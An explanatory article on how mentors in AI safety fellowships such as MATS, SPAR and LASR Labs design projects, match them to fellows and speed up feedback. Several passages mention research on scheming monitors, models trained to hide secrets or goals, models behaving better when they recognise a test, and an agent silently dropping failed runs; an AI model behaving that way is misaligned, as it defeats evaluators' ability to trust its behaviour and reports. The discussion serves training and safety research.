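# How mentors in AI safety fellowships design projects that train the fellow and produce useful research

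## What are these fellowships, and what is a fellow's project meant to achieve?

AI safety fellowships are short research programmes that pair newcomers with researchers already in the field. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it draws on machine learning experiments, mathematics, computer security and policy analysis. A fellow spends about three months on a piece of research, alone or in a small team, and a mentor supervises it, usually alongside projects of their own. Programmes use different names for these roles. MATS used to call its fellows scholars, SPAR calls them mentees, and at LASR Labs participants work under supervisors.

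### Three programmes

MATS began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. It is now a nonprofit working mainly from Berkeley and London. Its winter 2027 cohort runs for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April. Fellows commit 40 hours a week and receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Each also gets a monthly budget for compute (the processors that run AI models) of up to $16,000 for technical work and up to $8,000 for other work. MATS planned its summer 2026 round for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest up to then. Three years earlier it had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* by Rocket, Gil and colleagues.

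These terms change from round to round. MATS moved to three cohorts a year with the autumn 2026 cohort, which lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes a stipend cut from $40 to $30 an hour that made room for about 18 more fellows. After the main programme, fellows can apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months with continued mentorship. By MATS's count, more than 80% of applicants get it.

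SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. It began as a student project in spring 2023, when the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants. Kairos, a nonprofit, now runs it. The spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May with more than 130 projects, and SPAR called it the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date. Fellows work 5 to 20 hours a week, and many arrive with no research experience. SPAR advertises no stipend, though its *Research program for AI risks* mentions $7,000 in prizes at the previous year's Demo Day, the online conference that closes a round. For autumn 2025, Kairos counted 309 fellows on 80 projects, just under four per project. Kairos did not expect to run another round between spring and autumn 2026.

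LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) runs a 13-week, full-time, in-person programme in which participants work in teams of three or four. The winter 2027 round runs from 11 January to 9 April and pays £15,000, up from £11,000 in summer 2026, plus food, office space and flights. In "week 0", participants study and criticise a handful of candidate projects. They then state their preferences, LASR Labs sorts them into teams, and each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper.

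### How much work a project gets

A mentor planning a project needs to know how many hours of work will go into it, and this varies more than tenfold between formats. The hours below are calculated from the published schedules, counting a full-time week as 40 hours.

| | MATS | SPAR | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Winter 2027 | Spring 2026 | Winter 2027 |
| Length | 12 weeks | About 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
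| Hours a week, per person | 40 | 5 to 20 | Full-time |
| Pay | $19,200 | No stipend advertised | £15,000 |
| Labour | 480 hours per fellow (400 in a ten-week cohort) | 65 to 260 hours per fellow | 1,560 to 2,080 hours per team |

A SPAR fellow working five hours a week puts in less than two full-time weeks over the whole project. A LASR team has between three and a little over four times the hours of one MATS fellow, though it spends 120 to 160 of them in week 0, before it has a research question. The gap between SPAR and MATS is smaller per project than the table suggests, because four SPAR fellows, about the average team in autumn 2025, supply 260 to 1,040 hours, and a committed team can put in more work than a single MATS fellow. But SPAR fellows work in short stretches and must spend some of that time remembering where the work stood and updating three teammates. A MATS fellow who gets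 a six-month extension and works it full-time adds roughly 1,040 hours, more than twice the original allotment, so a mentor who counts on the extension can start a much larger project.

Mentors have much less time for a project than fellows do. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages between meetings. That is at least 12 hours over the programme, compared with the fellow's 480. SPAR lets mentors choose to spend between 2 and 10 hours a week, and looks for mentors with the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow. Fellows therefore work for days at a time without their mentor, and a project that needs the mentor's judgment every day will not fit either programme.

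### A useful result and a better researcher

In all three programmes, a project is meant to produce something other people can use, such as a finding, a method, a dataset or a policy proposal, and to leave the fellow better able to do research. When BASIS set up SPAR, its organisers said they wanted students to do research both for the contributions themselves and to gain experience and find out whether the work suited them. They thought the existing introductory courses left keen, technically strong students with no obvious next step.

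In a 2023 reply to a comment on its summer 2023 retrospective, the MATS team said it expected more impact from what fellows went on to do than from research finished during the programme. It hoped for great research, but often valued it as a way for fellows to become better researchers. The team added that the two goals are sometimes in tension, and that some mentors deliberately play down outputs and have fellows frequently drop or change their question after early results, to develop better research taste. The reply was a forum comment rather than a policy document, but MATS still describes its purpose in a similar way, as fixing a shortage of talent in the field.

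Training the fellow and producing useful research often do not conflict. One fellow from that summer told Rocket and colleagues that doing real research had removed the need to guess which skills to learn, because the work required them. The aims conflict when the quickest way to get a result lets the fellow avoid a skill they lack. According to a follow-up comment in the same thread, good output is a fair sign of good training, except that a fellow who is handed a ready-made project can produce an excellent paper without learning to form new ideas or choose between directions. Frequent pivoting can cause the opposite problem. A fellow who abandons four questions in ten weeks has practised choosing four times but may have nothing to publish. When the summer 2023 programme ended, three quarters of the fellows still named their publication record as an obstacle to a safety career.

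LASR Labs, by contrast, says it is "built for research output" and distinguishes itself from programmes based on individual mentorship or open-ended exploration. Every team there works towards an academic paper. The paper is also partly meant to help participants start a career. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*, which announces a £230,010 grant, gives the purpose as helping people move into full-time AI safety careers, and LASR presents the published result as evidence that the participant can do research. LASR and the MATS team both want more working researchers, but they disagree on whether a newcomer gains more from spending three months finishing one project or from being free to drop a project during that time.

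Mentors also have a stake in what a project achieves, because they could spend their time on other work. In Rocket and colleagues' survey of winter 2023-24 mentors, 95% said that taking on an additional fellow would reduce progress on their own projects. Yet the benefits they most often named were helping new researchers, gaining experience as mentors, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their particular projects. A mentor who wants help with an experiment already under way has reason to give the fellow a tightly specified piece of it, while one who came mainly to train people can let the fellow explore. MATS and SPAR both promise mentors research assistance and practice at supervising, so a single cohort will contain both kinds of mentor.

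### Depth, breadth and taste

"A better researcher" is vague, and MATS breaks it into three qualities that it tries to select for and develop.

Depth is a thorough grasp of one specialist area, with enough skill in programming, machine learning or mathematics to do something new there. Breadth is knowledge of the rest of the field, including which organisations pursue which ideas, what useful tools neighbouring subjects offer, and how to review a literature. Taste is judgment about direction, which Rocket and colleagues defined for summer 2023 as knowing what first steps to take, which assumptions to question, what new hypotheses to consider and when to give up on a line of work. The winter 2023-24 definition added how to measure progress, how to present findings, and how to weigh risks such as safety research making AI systems more capable. An earlier MATS scheme also had breadth and depth,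 but with "epistemology" in place of taste.

Suppose a fellow is building a test for deception in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Depth lets the fellow write the code and run the test correctly. Breadth lets the fellow know that another group published something similar last year. Taste helps the fellow suspect, when the results look good in week three, that the test is only picking up how long the answers are. It also helps the fellow think of an easy way to check, and drop the test if the suspicion is right.

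A project develops depth more readily than breadth, because the fellow uses the methods every day but has to fit wider reading around the work. In summer 2023, MATS tried to add breadth with a course, Alignment 201, which had four discussion sessions before the research began. About a quarter of the fellows attended none, and only about 15% attended all four. Rocket and colleagues attributed this to mentors setting their own reading and sometimes telling fellows to give the course low priority. One former fellow commented under the retrospective that MATS had meant concentrating on a few areas and reading less about everything else. The following winter, MATS replaced the course with discussions of AI safety strategy held during the research.

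Taste depends more than the other two on how the mentor sets up the project, because it is skill in making decisions, and a fellow can only practise it on decisions that are still open. If the mentor has already settled the question, the method and the stopping point, the fellow may learn a good deal by watching but gets little practice. In LASR's week 0, participants argue over the merits of several projects before they are committed to one, which looks like an attempt to keep some of that practice in a programme otherwise aimed at producing a paper. Programmes try to score taste, mostly by asking fellows and mentors for ratings.

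### Neither a course exercise nor an agenda

Unlike a student doing a course exercise, a fellow can't be sure that their project can succeed. The teacher who sets an exercise already knows the answer, or at least what a good answer looks like, so a student who gets stuck knows that a solution exists. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches in this way. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes it as a bootcamp of four to five weeks, with a public curriculum, that gives engineers the skills to enter research programmes. A fellow who gets stuck has to work out whether the code is wrong, the method is wrong or the effect was never there.

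A research agenda is a set of connected questions, larger than any one project, that a researcher or organisation may pursue for years. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that takes MATS fellows, wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks in terms of their internal mechanisms. That is too much to complete in 12 weeks, and most fellows there work on several projects during their stay. In each MATS stream, one mentor or a small group of mentors similarly leads fellows through related projects under a shared agenda.

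A scoped project is a question from a research agenda, narrowed until a particular fellow can answer it in the time available. It can be very small and still be research. For summer 2023, one MATS mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Unlike homework, the problem had no known solution, and the mentor told applicants not to expect to solve it. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 survey of the projects on offer at four programmes, calls a fellowship project "more like a bet than a menu". The comparison is apt because the mentor commits a fellow's three months to one question before anyone knows whether the answer will be worth having.

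Some of these projects are educational exercises, meaning that their main product is what the fellow learned and no one outside the team uses the result. The term does not imply bad work, and it does not depend on publication. A published paper is an educational exercise if no later researcher builds or acts on it, while a two-page note showing that a popular method fails is not, provided it stops another group from wasting a month on that method. Mentors sometimes offer projects mainly for training. In SPAR's first round, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, an AI company, offered open-source software projects that BASIS listed as a way for students to develop research engineering skills. Most of the other projects in that round, which had a dozen or so in total, set out to answer research questions. Even the software projects could be useful to others, since anyone can use open-source code.

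## Who chooses the project, and how is it matched to the fellow's skill?

A fellow may apply to work on a question that a mentor has already written down, pick one from a list in the first week, or arrive with only an area of interest. Mentors who know the fellow before settling on a question can tailor it to them, but those who have already advertised one have to find a suitable fellow.

### Three routes to a question

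MATS selects people before projects. For winter 2024-25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only 80 places. MATS staff are not experts in every branch of the field, so they asked 12 advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers to rate the applicants. MATS generally accepted those rated 7 out of 10 or higher, plus some rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. The accepted mentors then chose the fellows, and the fellows often chose the project. MATS calls this a "chain of trust" because each group relies on the judgment of the one before it.

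The advisers were a recent addition. A year earlier, according to Rocket and colleagues, the MATS executive team had chosen the mentors itself and let them choose the fellows, because mentors could best judge who could contribute to their projects. Bringing in advisers also gave those advisers some say over topics. In winter 2024-25, interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of the accepted mentors than of the applicants, and researchers working on evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) made up a larger one. A fellow therefore chooses within an area that other people have already judged worth funding. Outsiders could do little to check those judgments, because MATS at first withheld the advisers' names to get candid ratings, though it later published some of them.

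Mentors and fellows usually share the choice of project. In winter 2023-24, the most common arrangement was for the mentor to "shape" the fellow's choice, though some mentors assigned a topic or offered a list. *Applying to MATS*, a guide to the summer 2026 round, describes a similar pattern, in which most fellows scope an independent project with their mentor in the early weeks.

SPAR mentors choose a project before they choose a fellow. They write a short description, SPAR publishes it, and fellows apply to the projects they like. For the autumn 2025 round, mentors had until 20 July to apply, and applications for fellows opened a week later. Mentors were free to drop a project if they disliked the applications, so they risked little by advertising an ambitious question. But mentors have to decide how hard the project is before meeting anyone who might do it, so most of the matching happens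 through selection.

At LASR Labs, the candidate projects already exist when week 0 begins. LASR Labs does not tell applicants who writes them, but it presents each round's topics alongside its supervisors, so the supervisors probably propose most of them. These supervisors come from places such as Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Since LASR Labs forms the teams, a fellow may spend 12 weeks on their second or third choice. Working in teams makes matching easier because three or four people can cover a project's requirements between them, while a lone fellow would need every skill.

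### What mentors offered in 2026

MATS asks applicants to choose among streams, and the stream descriptions show that mentors within the programme handle the choice of project differently. The table compares five streams from 2026. The Anthropic and biosecurity streams appear in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, a guide to that round, and the agent foundations stream ran in MATS's summer round. The first two rows list the skills MATS asks of everyone in its empirical track, the group of streams in which fellows run experiments on AI models. The fourth row comes from MATS's description of a theory stream based in London.

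| Stream | Skills wanted | Who supplies the question | When the topic is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box monitoring | Python; designing and running experiments on AI models | The mentor, with every fellow on the same project | Before fellows arrive |
| Anthropic | The same | Mentors pitch projects, and fellows may pitch their own | Week 2 |
| Agent foundations | Philosophy and mathematics | Mentor and fellow together, starting from the mentor's current research | By week 2 |
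| Theory | Mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university | The mentor offers a few problems and the fellow tries each | By week 3 |
| AI and biosecurity | Doing technical work without help from the mentor | The fellow, with the mentor's agreement | After a week of trying several, if needed |

The first stream builds monitors that use only what an AI system writes and does to look for scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. The mentor sets the overall project but gives fellows a lot of freedom over day-to-day decisions and direction, and hopes that after a few weeks they will understand the project better than the mentor does. So a fellow in this stream may make more research decisions than one who picks a topic freely and then follows the mentor's instructions each week.

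In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try them out before stating their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. During the trial week, fellows can find out that a dataset is unusable, or that they dislike the work, before they commit.

Mentors in the two theoretical streams look for skills that are harder to list. The agent foundations mentor, who studies when people could justifiably trust an AI system, says a fellow's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A fellow would probably need mathematics to prove theorems and philosophy to see which ones are worth proving. The London mentor would like fellows who can do productive research without a formal problem statement, and considers machine learning experience an optional extra.

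In the biosecurity stream, the mentor gives strategic advice based on epidemiology and policy, meets the fellow for half an hour twice a week, and warns that they will not debug code. Fellows can choose a project outside the mentor's themes if the mentor agrees that it is useful and viable. Fellows have the most freedom in MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, a track for people who want to start organisations. One group of mentors there gives fellows working on new products full freedom, and expects them to arrive with rough ideas about direction but not a polished pitch.

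Other streams give fellows much less choice. One mentor in MATS's autumn 2026 empirical track tells applicants not to expect to work on their "own research idea", and puts fellows in teams of two or three on projects from a fixed list. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, assigns projects by default but will consider ideas from fellows.

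SPAR listings also vary, mostly in how much of the project the mentor has already worked out. Of the 137 projects SPAR listed for spring 2026, one from Wen Xing of MATS comes with the experiment already designed. The fellow tells AI models to hide something in their written reasoning, using identical instructions whether the thing to hide is harmless or harmful. If the models follow the instructions less often when it is harmful, that suggests some resistance to causing harm rather than a general weakness at following instructions. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio also specifies the method, which is to compare three to five existing systems of regulation, such as controls on explosives, to judge whether screening orders for synthetic DNA is likely to work.

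Katja Grace of AI Impacts, by contrast, offers data from four rounds of a survey of AI experts and asks the fellow to look for patterns and publish them. Although the data already exist, this project may well be harder for a beginner than Xing's, because the fellow has to decide which patterns would interest anyone, and a newcomer has little basis for judging that. Xing's project requires more programming, but the fellow knows what each possible result would mean.

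### How mentors find out what an applicant can do

Mentors need to know a fellow's skill to fit a project to it, but most have never worked with the applicant. In winter 2023-24, MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants, and individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Many mentors wrote their own application questions, and three that Rocket and colleagues reproduce test quite different things.

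David Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, and why they liked it. Such a system is a mathematical description of something that sometimes changes smoothly and sometimes jumps, with some randomness. The question quickly screens out applicants without the mathematics, and the "why" lets the others show judgment. Jessica Rumbelow asked applicants how much they could discover about what an AI model had learned from its training data if they could question it as often as they liked but not look inside it. She then asked how their answer would change if they could see the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in its inputs or internal settings. There is no single right answer, so the mentor sees how many experiments the applicant thinks of and whether they would work.

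Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability. This is probably the best evidence of how a fellow will behave in week one, since the applicant has to pick a problem, get something running and explain an uncertain result. It also takes the most time, and not everyone has ten spare hours. Nanda made his final choice after a month of remote training that ended in a research sprint.

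Coding ability is easier to test, and MATS paid CodeSignal, a company that runs programming assessments, to test applicants for mentors whose projects involved experiments. The tests covered general programming but not machine learning. MATS could afford them for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors first had to read the applications to decide who should take one, which used up some of the time the tests were meant to save. Of the fellows who got in, 40% had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors could see the scores when they chose, so the gap shows that they cared about programming or something that goes with it, not that high scorers did better research.

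Some mentors put other qualities ahead of the test score. Two of them accepted a disproportionate share of the fellows with lower scores. One of the two had rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a near-perfect one, and later told MATS that they wished their applicants had more programming experience. The rejected applicants may have been weak in other ways, but the mentor still had to plan projects around a gap that the test had measured.

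MATS has since moved more of this testing to the start. For winter 2027, it gave every applicant a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track then took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, with the coding part taking three to five hours. Only applicants who passed could choose streams. Mentors then ran their own interviews and work tests, and mentors and applicants ranked each other to decide the offers. Because MATS has already tested empirical applicants' coding, mentors can spend the interview on how they think.

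Mentors look for different skills in a fellow depending on what help they can give. Arthur Conmy, whose summer 2026 stream tested interpretability methods on safety problems, told MATS applicants that he likes being closely involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute fast. He can therefore take a quick engineer with unproven judgment. The biosecurity mentor who won't debug code needs a fellow who can handle the technical work alone and wants strategic advice. An applicant might suit one of these mentors and fail with the other, which is a good reason to let mentors choose fellows and not to read too much into a rejection.

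### One question, three projects

To illustrate how a mentor might use that knowledge, suppose the mentor wants to know whether language models break rules more often when they cannot tell they are being tested. The answer matters because companies test models before releasing them, and a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than with real users.

The first fellow is a strong engineer who has never done research and will work full-time for 12 weeks. The mentor supplies the question and an existing set of test scenarios. The engineer builds a tool that rewrites each scenario to look more like ordinary use, then runs both versions on several models. That might take two weeks, and the coding is the easy part for this fellow. If the models break more rules in the rewritten scenarios, they may have failed to notice the test, or the longer prompt may have made the rule easier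 to miss. The mentor leaves the engineer to think of such explanations, rather than listing them in the first meeting, and to design comparisons that distinguish between them.

The second fellow is a PhD student in experimental psychology, also full-time, who is new to AI safety. The student knows about control conditions but not what the field has tried or which version of the question people need answered. The mentor provides working code and a short reading list, and asks the student to propose a narrower question by the end of week two. The student might ask which clues show a model that it is being tested, or whether a model can behave as if it has noticed a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The mentor rejects the question only if somebody has already answered it or if no likely answer would change how people test models.

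The third fellow is an undergraduate with ten hours a week for 13 weeks, or 130 hours. The mentor decides almost everything in advance. The student gets one model, 100 scenarios, code that already runs, and a single clue to remove, which is the obviously made-up company names that appear in many tests. The student replaces them with realistic names, reruns the scenarios and compares how often the model breaks the rules before and after the change. The student still has to work out how to check that the new names changed nothing else. If that goes well, they choose the next clue. The result will be small, but it will be complete even if exams end the project early, and anyone who writes such tests could use it.

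In each version, the mentor supplies whatever would take the fellow too long to learn and leaves open the decision the fellow most needs to practise. Available time matters as much as talent. The PhD student can spend 80 hours, or two full-time weeks, choosing a question and still have 400 hours to answer it, but 80 hours would take the undergraduate eight of their thirteen weeks. An equally skilled undergraduate should therefore still get a smaller choice than the PhD student.

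### The mentor's question or the fellow's?

The simplest argument for having the mentor set the question is that it saves time. Spending two weeks choosing one takes up a sixth of a 12-week programme and a fifth of a 10-week one. The mentor is also more likely to know which questions others have already answered, which sound important but won't produce useful results, and which a newcomer could finish. One hands-off mentor on MATS's autumn 2026 empirical track, who works on the risk of AI systems scheming or escaping control, offers fellows about five projects "to set scholars up for success". The mentor considers them all tractable and important, and expects fellows to take responsibility for the one they pick.

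Some fellows agree. One from winter 2023-24 told Rocket and colleagues that their mentor's advice on research directions was consistently good and that their work would have been far less valuable if they had been alone. Another, whose mentor knew the project only at a high level, liked the intellectual freedom but wanted more involvement. A third said the direction "was left quite open ended" and that they were mostly on their own.

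There is less evidence that mentors advance their own research by setting the question. In the same cohort, many fewer mentors reported progress on their own agenda than had hoped for it. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors expecting more than could be done in ten weeks. A mentor who overestimates what a fellow can do in that time will also tend to set questions that are too big, and a fellow who did not choose the question may feel less able to say so.

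Choosing the question gives a fellow practice that is hard to get any other way, and a fellow who goes on to lead projects will have to find tractable problems themselves. The fellow may also know something the mentor doesn't, especially if they come from another field, and people tend to work harder on a question they care about. For one *Founding and Field-Building* mentor, the fellow's excitement about the direction matters more than anything except whether the mentor has the right knowledge to support it.

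These comments don't allow a fair comparison of the two approaches. They come from individual fellows in a satisfaction survey, and the fellows who chose freely had different mentors, subjects and experience from those who chose from a list. A fellow's satisfaction may depend more on how attentive the mentor was than on how much say the fellow had. In the winter comments, fellows complained more about absent mentors than about freedom.

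The two sides are also closer than they seem, because choosing a project involves several skills. A researcher has to think of questions, compare them, narrow one down and know when to give it up. Fellows practice comparing questions in the Anthropic stream's trial week, using a few days of real results, and in LASR's week 0, through argument. The mentor of the black-box monitoring stream chooses the project but leaves many of the later decisions to the fellows. Of these skills, only thinking of a question requires the fellow to start without one, and it is probably the hardest to learn in two weeks.

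For most first projects, it seems best for the mentor to offer a short list and the fellow to spend a week or so trying out the options. This takes perhaps 40 hours of the fellow's time, gives them practice in comparing questions and limits the damage from a bad choice. A fellow who has already finished research elsewhere can reasonably ask for more freedom, and one with only a few hours a week should probably accept less. This judgment is based on how the arrangements work, and a programme could test it by having some mentors offer lists while others in the same subject let fellows choose freely.

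### What AI agents change

AI agents can now write code, run it and act on the results with little supervision, so they can do much of the well-specified work that mentors used to give newcomers. Fellowship programmes have begun to adjust. MATS expects fellows on its empirical track to have a solid understanding of Python "with and without AI coding tools" and to know which experiments are worth running. It also forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test allows it.

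LASR Labs already offered guidance on automating research work in its summer 2026 round. In its call for winter 2027, it added an interest in "augmented/automated research skills" to the reasons for applying. It also added that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that hiring managers cite research taste as one of the most important skills they look for. LASR Labs does not link these additions to AI agents, but one would expect them if it thought that carrying out a project had become easier than choosing a good one.

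The rest of this is inference. If an agent can do a tightly specified piece of a mentor's experiment, the mentor has less reason to give that piece to a fellow. Writing the instructions for a newcomer takes about as long as writing them for an agent, and the agent may finish the same day. The mentor still needs a fellow to notice when a result looks odd, think of another explanation and decide what to try next. A project set by the mentor can easily leave the fellow no room to make these decisions, so agents give mentors more reason to leave them to the fellow, even when the mentor supplies the question.

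In the invented example, the engineer's rewriting tool might now take two days instead of two weeks, so the engineer would reach the hard part, working out what the result means, in the first week. The PhD student who can't write much code could test three candidate questions before picking one, instead of reading about them and having time to try only one. The undergraduate's output would grow the most, since 130 hours might now cover ten clues instead of one or two, but the undergraduate may also learn less. Someone who has never written an experiment by hand will find it hard to notice that an agent has silently dropped the scenarios that failed to run, so a mentor might sensibly insist that the undergraduate do the first clue without help.

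Faster work also puts more strain on the mentor. A fellow who needs five days for an experiment brings one result to each weekly meeting, while a fellow who runs three experiments a day with an agent creates many more decisions about what to do next, and the mentor still has only an hour a week. The fellow has to make most of those decisions alone or wait for the mentor. A mentor who expects heavy use of agents should therefore care more about an applicant's judgment than their coding speed, and should agree early on which decisions the fellow can make without asking.

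Agents also make it harder to select fellows. A ten-hour take-home research task used to show what an applicant could do, but an agent may now do much of the work. A ban on agents is hard to enforce and would test a way of working that the fellow will soon abandon. If agents are allowed, the finished work is less informative, but a mentor can still ask in an interview why the applicant chose that problem, what they tried first and which result they trust least.

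This depends on how reliable agents are at the particular work. If checking an agent's code takes as long as writing it, the engineer's work will still take two weeks, and a mentor should keep choosing fellows who can build things themselves. Mathematical theory, policy interviews and laboratory work may change at a different pace from machine learning experiments. A mentor can test this by giving the planned project to an agent for a day before offering it to a fellow. If the agent finishes it, the question was too small or left too few decisions open, and the mentor still has time to change it.

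## How do mentors get quick feedback from a research project?

A fellow with 12 weeks has time to recover from several mistakes if each is discovered within days. Researchers call the time between trying something and learning whether it worked a feedback loop, and every project has more than one. An experiment can take minutes or weeks to produce a result. The mentor judges what the result means and what to do next, usually once a week. Readers outside the project find gaps that the fellow and mentor have stopped noticing, often after the programme has ended.

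Projects that produce quick results still need quick criticism. In the invented example of a deception test that only measures how long the answers are, the first run can return an excellent score within an hour, and forty more runs will do the same. The fellow loses a week if the mentor asks about answer length at the next meeting, but loses the whole project if nobody asks until a stranger reads the finished paper.

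### Results within hours

The easiest way to speed up an experiment is usually to use a smaller model. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored for MATS since its early cohorts. In an older guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, he told newcomers that once they had the basics, simple experiments on small models should take minutes, not hours or days. A fellow who waits a working week for each result will see only 12 in a 12-week programme. Findings from a small model may not hold in a large one, so once the design has settled, the fellow still has to repeat the main experiment on a larger model.

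Fellows get a first result sooner when they start from existing code and data. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) advises beginners who can't yet pick a good question to extend a published paper slightly or ask a mentor for one. Fellows can also try to reproduce a published paper's numbers, which soon shows whether their own code works. Keeping everything small does limit what the fellow learns, however. A reader commenting on Nanda's guide wrote that long training runs limit how many experiments fit into a sprint, but that experience with them is highly sought after in industry.

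Fast results help only if researchers can tell whether they are right. Nanda's example is a lie detector for language models, which is hard to test because researchers rarely know when a model is lying. They get round this by making a "model organism", a model that they have deliberately trained to have a false belief, a hidden goal or a deceptive habit. Nanda suggests that newcomers experiment with the models released by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, which are trained to hide a secret word. A fellow who tries to extract the word can check each guess immediately. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his own team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on stand-in tasks that researchers can test on today's models. Favouring testable tasks could draw people towards topics that are merely easy to measure, but within a project it exposes mistakes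 early.

A baseline is the simplest method that might do the job, such as asking the model directly whether it lied. If the fellow runs one in the first few days, they know what score a cleverer method has to beat. In his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends also finding a ceiling, the score the whole system would reach if one difficult part worked perfectly. The researcher finds it by cheating on that part. Suppose a fellow thinks a lie detector would work better on short summaries than on whole conversations. Before building a tool to write the summaries, the fellow can write a few dozen good ones by hand. If the detector doesn't beat the baseline with those, the tool is probably not worth building.

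For quick feedback on a mathematical project, Steinhardt advises running simulations to see whether a claim is true before trying to prove it. He also advises looking for counterexamples, since one counterexample can rule out a whole method of proof.

### Why the doubtful step comes first

Most people start with the parts of a project they know how to do. Steinhardt used to do this and often finished the easy parts, then met a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to throw away the whole plan. He says he made little progress for over a year, then averaged one project every four months after he changed his approach, though he gives other changes some of the credit.

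Steinhardt advises starting with the steps that give the most information per unit of time. These aren't always the hardest steps, because "hard" can mean slow or likely to fail. A long calculation that a researcher has done many times before is slow but safe, so it can wait. In a simple case, Steinhardt's advice leads to an exact rule.

Suppose a project succeeds only if every step does. Each step takes time t and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The researcher learns the outcome at the end of each step and stops at the first failure. The expected time is then lowest if the researcher takes the steps in increasing order of t/(1 − p), the step's duration divided by its chance of failure.

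To derive this, take two neighbouring steps, A and B, and swap them. The swap doesn't affect the steps before them. It doesn't affect the later steps either, because the researcher reaches those only if A and B both succeed, and the chance of that is the same in either order. So only the time spent on A and B can change. With A first, the researcher always spends t_A, and spends t_B only if A succeeds, which makes the expected time t_A + p_A·t_B. With B first, it is t_B + p_B·t_A. Doing A first is therefore quicker when

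t_A + p_A·t_B < t_B + p_B·t_A.

Collecting the terms gives t_A(1 − p_B) < t_B(1 − p_A), and dividing both sides by (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) gives

t_A/(1 − p_A) < t_B/(1 − p_B).

Any order that breaks the rule has two neighbouring steps the wrong way round, and swapping them saves time. Repeating this eventually puts the steps in increasing order, and no other order is quicker. A step that cannot fail goes last, however short it is.

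For example, a fellow might need three weeks to build a dataset, with a 90% chance of success, and one week to check whether the effect they want to study exists, with a 50% chance. Dividing each step's time by its chance of failure gives 3/0.1 = 30 for the dataset and 1/0.5 = 2 for the check, so the check should come first. Starting with the check takes 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 weeks on average, compared with 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 weeks for starting with the dataset. The order doesn't change the 45% chance that both steps succeed or the four weeks a successful project takes, so checking first saves time only when the project fails. If the effect doesn't exist, a fellow who checked first finds out after one week and has 11 weeks left for another question.

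The rule sometimes puts the easy step first. Steinhardt compares a half-hour task that has a 90% chance of success with a four-hour task that has a 40% chance. Dividing each task's time by its chance of failure gives 5 hours and about 6.7 hours, so the half-hour task should come first. He thought this method became unworkable with more than two tasks because the researcher would have to compare every possible order, but the swapping argument avoids that. He also considered a case in which the researcher can discover a failure at any moment during a task. The four-hour task then narrowly comes first, because the researcher will probably not have to spend all four hours to find out that it fails.

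Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and Steinhardt says he made up the numbers in his examples. The rule is most useful when the ratios are far apart, like 30 and 2, since even bad guesses will then put them in the right order.

Often the doubtful step depends on the slow one. For example, the fellow can't check for an effect in a dataset that doesn't exist yet. Steinhardt's solution is to do a small version of the slow step first, by downloading a few thousand examples and reading some of them before processing the rest. In the invented project on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, the engineer could rewrite 20 scenarios by hand on the first day, before building a tool to rewrite hundreds.

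When a newcomer's experiment fails, the mentor also has to work out why. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment rules out only one of many ways to carry out an idea, and a newcomer's attempt may have failed because of a bug. Checking the code against a known answer helps here too. If the fellow's code reproduces a published result and then finds nothing on the new question, the idea is more likely to be at fault.

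Doing the steps in the wrong order wastes less time when AI agents speed up the coding, although agents don't make a doubtful idea more likely to be true. If an agent cuts the work on the dataset from three weeks to three working days, starting with the dataset takes 1.5 weeks on average and starting with the check takes 1.3, so the difference shrinks from 1.4 weeks to one working day. The order still matters for steps that agents can't speed up, such as recruiting people for a study.

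### Committing in stages

Nanda applies the same idea to choosing fellows for his MATS stream. He commits a little time to many people, sees how they work, and then commits much more to a few.

After the ten-hour application task in winter 2023-24, Nanda accepted 30 people for about five weeks of online training that began on 20 November. According to Rocket and colleagues, the first three weeks included lectures, reading groups, pair programming and live sessions in which participants watched Nanda do research. They also debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. In the last two weeks, they worked in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then chose ten people for the ten-week research phase in Berkeley, based mainly on the sprint.

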